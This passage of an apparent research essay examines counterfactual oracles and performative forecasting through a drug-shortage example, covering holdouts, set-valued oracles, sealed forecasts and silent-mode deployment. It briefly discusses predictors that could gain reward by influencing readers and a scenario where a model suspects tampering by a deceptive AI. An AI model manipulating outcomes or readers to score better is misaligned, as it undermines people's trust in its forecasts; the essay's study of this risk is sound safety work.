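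The holdout then no longer works as a measurement, but the counterfactual oracle still gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward whenever people read the answer. It can learn from hidden answers to other questions, although its estimate for the ingredient is then only as good as the comparison between those questions and this one.

The agency could similarly pool many ingredients and withhold forecasts for some of them to estimate an average effect for ingredients of that kind. This approach would not help much with a question about a worldwide financial crisis, which has few precedents and affects nearly every market that might serve as a comparison.

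### Answers about a world in which nobody reads them

A Predictor trained only on answers that nobody read never learns how its answers affect outcomes. Once published, its forecasts would be wrong in the same way as the first Predictor's, too low in region B and too high for the wholesalers' medicine.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) raises the basic objection that a person who reads an answer to the question "what if nobody reads this?" is no longer in the situation the answer describes. He is concerned about an oracle's freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers, which a capable system could learn to exploit. He doesn't consider the oracle's influence a problem, because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn.

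Heitzig would remove that freedom by having the system report a range. The system would start from the rate when no answer is given, calculate the rate that would result from publishing that number, and repeat the calculation with each new result. In region B this gives the same sequence as repeated retraining, but the system works it out before publishing anything. The reported range would be 15% to 25%. In the smoother panic-buying example, if shortages occur in 20% of months without a forecast, the range would shrink to 20% alone. It would exclude the self-consistent forecast of 80%, which the calculation would not reach from the no-forecast rate.

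This simple form of the result requires that a higher forecast never makes the outcome less likely, and that people react to a range no more extremely than they would to some single number within it. The wholesalers violate the first condition. Heitzig's more general method would give them a range of 30% to 60%, which includes the right forecast of 40% but offers little guidance on how much to order. Holdouts are still necessary under the proposal, because the calculation starts from the no-release rate, which somebody has to measure.

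Warnings are a partial exception to Heitzig's objection. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks usually want to use the prediction to prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a wholesaler deciding whether to order extra stock needs to know that the risk of a shortage is 60% if nobody orders extra.

The agency doesn't have to discard the months in which people read its forecasts. The holdout months give the rate of 0.15 without a forecast, and the months with randomly shifted forecasts give the slope of 0.6 when people read one. A Predictor trained on both kinds of month can predict outcomes with or without a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke excluded answers that people read because they assumed a system that would exploit any reward for influence. The Scientist AI design is meant to remove that reward from training by other means, so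 it can use these records as evidence.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) found a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. But they also found that retraining on data that predictions have distorted can improve the guarantees on how well a model generalizes, which is a theoretical reason to keep such data.

### Are the hidden cases typical?

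People who are used to receiving a forecast may react when none arrives. Suppose region B's pharmacies take silence as a bad sign and stock up as if the forecast had been 0.20. Shortages would then occur in 22% of the months when the forecast is withheld. That is the correct shortage rate for when an expected forecast is missing, but not for a region where nobody expects one.

In a Scientist AI, silence might really be a bad sign, because the scaffold withholds answers it classifies as dangerous. Random withholding would weaken that signal. If the scaffold withheld 1% of answers for safety and another 9% at random, only one in ten withheld answers would indicate danger. Telling pharmacies in advance that most gaps are random should also calm them. The agency could leave some regions without forecasts for a year, long enough for people to stop waiting for them, and compare those regions with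 others that miss only one month.

A very low hiding rate causes further problems. If a counterfactual oracle hides one answer in 100 and learns only from those cases, it needs 122,500 questions to collect 1,225 training cases. An advanced predictor might also draw strange conclusions from an event it considers very unlikely.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discussed that second problem at a time when they expected large language models to become general predictors of the world. They considered having people commit to ignoring a model's output whenever a random number generator produced a certain value. Users would then ask the model to predict a world in which that value had come up. But the model might attribute the value to tampering by a deceptive AI, and its predictions would then describe what that AI would do.

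This suspicion is stronger when answers are hidden less often. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a hostile AI controls the generator and always hides the output. If an honest generator hides one answer in a thousand, a hidden answer raises the chance of tampering to about one in a thousand. If it hides one in a million, the chance rises to one half. With a holdout of 5% or 10%, the suspicion would hardly grow. A Scientist AI should not form this suspicion on questions about withholding, because its designers require it to treat the withheld answer as an intervention, which gives no evidence about the past.

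Hubinger and colleagues also objected that other AI systems might predict what the hidden output would have been, and people might act on those predictions. Hiding outputs more often would not solve this problem. They were "generally pessimistic about conditioning on ignoring the model's output", and thought users would probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI at all. A forecast of next month's shortages would then describe a market without tools that its wholesalers may already be using.

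Another option is to ask the model only about the past, which its predictions can't influence. That could suit some research questions, but a health agency needs predictions about next month.

### Staggered, delayed and sealed forecasts

An agency that won't leave anyone permanently without forecasts can introduce them in stages. Suppose it randomly divides 250 similar markets into ten groups of 25. The first group starts receiving forecasts after one month, the second after two, and so on until the last starts after ten. This produces 25 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1,375 market-months without a forecast, slightly more than the 1,225 needed if the months are independent. The agency can also compare markets with and without forecasts in the same month, so growing demand or a bad flu season would affect both groups equally.

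The comparison ends when the last group joins. If a new factory changes the no-release rate two years later, the agency will have no unexposed markets left to measure the change. With a permanent holdout, the agency could keep measuring the rate, but some places would always be without a forecast.

Delaying a forecast gives everybody less help instead of giving some people none. If the agency publishes each month's forecast on the 16th, that forecast can't have influenced shortages that began in the first half of the month. But the previous forecast may still affect those two weeks, because pharmacies may have extra stock that they bought after seeing it. The delay can also remove most of the benefit, since wholesalers who need ten days to get a delivery could prevent few of that month's shortages.

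A sealed forecast is a prediction that the system records in advance and nobody opens until the outcome is known. An ordinary holdout only has to record what happened when no forecast was released, whereas a sealed forecast also tests how well the system predicted that outcome. Because no one can act on sealed forecasts, developers can use them to compare Predictor versions without rewarding the one that influenced outcomes most, provided no other forecast is circulating.

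To compare the two versions fairly, the developers would have to ask each for the risk of a shortage if the agency publishes nothing. In the earlier trial, Version 2's forecast of 0.05 beat Version 1's 0.25 because it changed the outcome. If the developers had sealed both forecasts, shortages would have occurred in 15% of months and the versions would have tied, since each was ten points off. Sealing alone would not have made the test fair, because 0.25 was the correct answer for a published forecast.

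### Holdouts in deployed systems

The closest current practice to a sealed forecast is silent mode in hospitals, where a model runs on real patients but doctors don't see its output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a medical imaging platform that requires silent-mode validation before doctors see any model's results. The platform logs every input and output, the model version and how doctors interacted with the result. If monitoring later detects a problem, the model goes through silent validation again, and if the problem remains, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

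Silent mode tests a model before doctors can respond to it, but it stops measuring untreated risk once the model is in use. No published account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a permanent random holdout for a deployed general-purpose AI system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organizations manage AI systems in use, notes that untreated holdouts could show what would have happened without a model's advice, but that ethical, regulatory, clinical or operational constraints can rule them out.

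The same review describes an alternative for medical imaging, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the imaging model's predictions. Staff then investigate the disagreements. This method doesn't require withholding predictions and can reveal when the imaging model misreads scans, although the language model can also make mistakes. The method can't provide a no-release rate, because the radiologists may have seen the imaging model's prediction before writing their reports.
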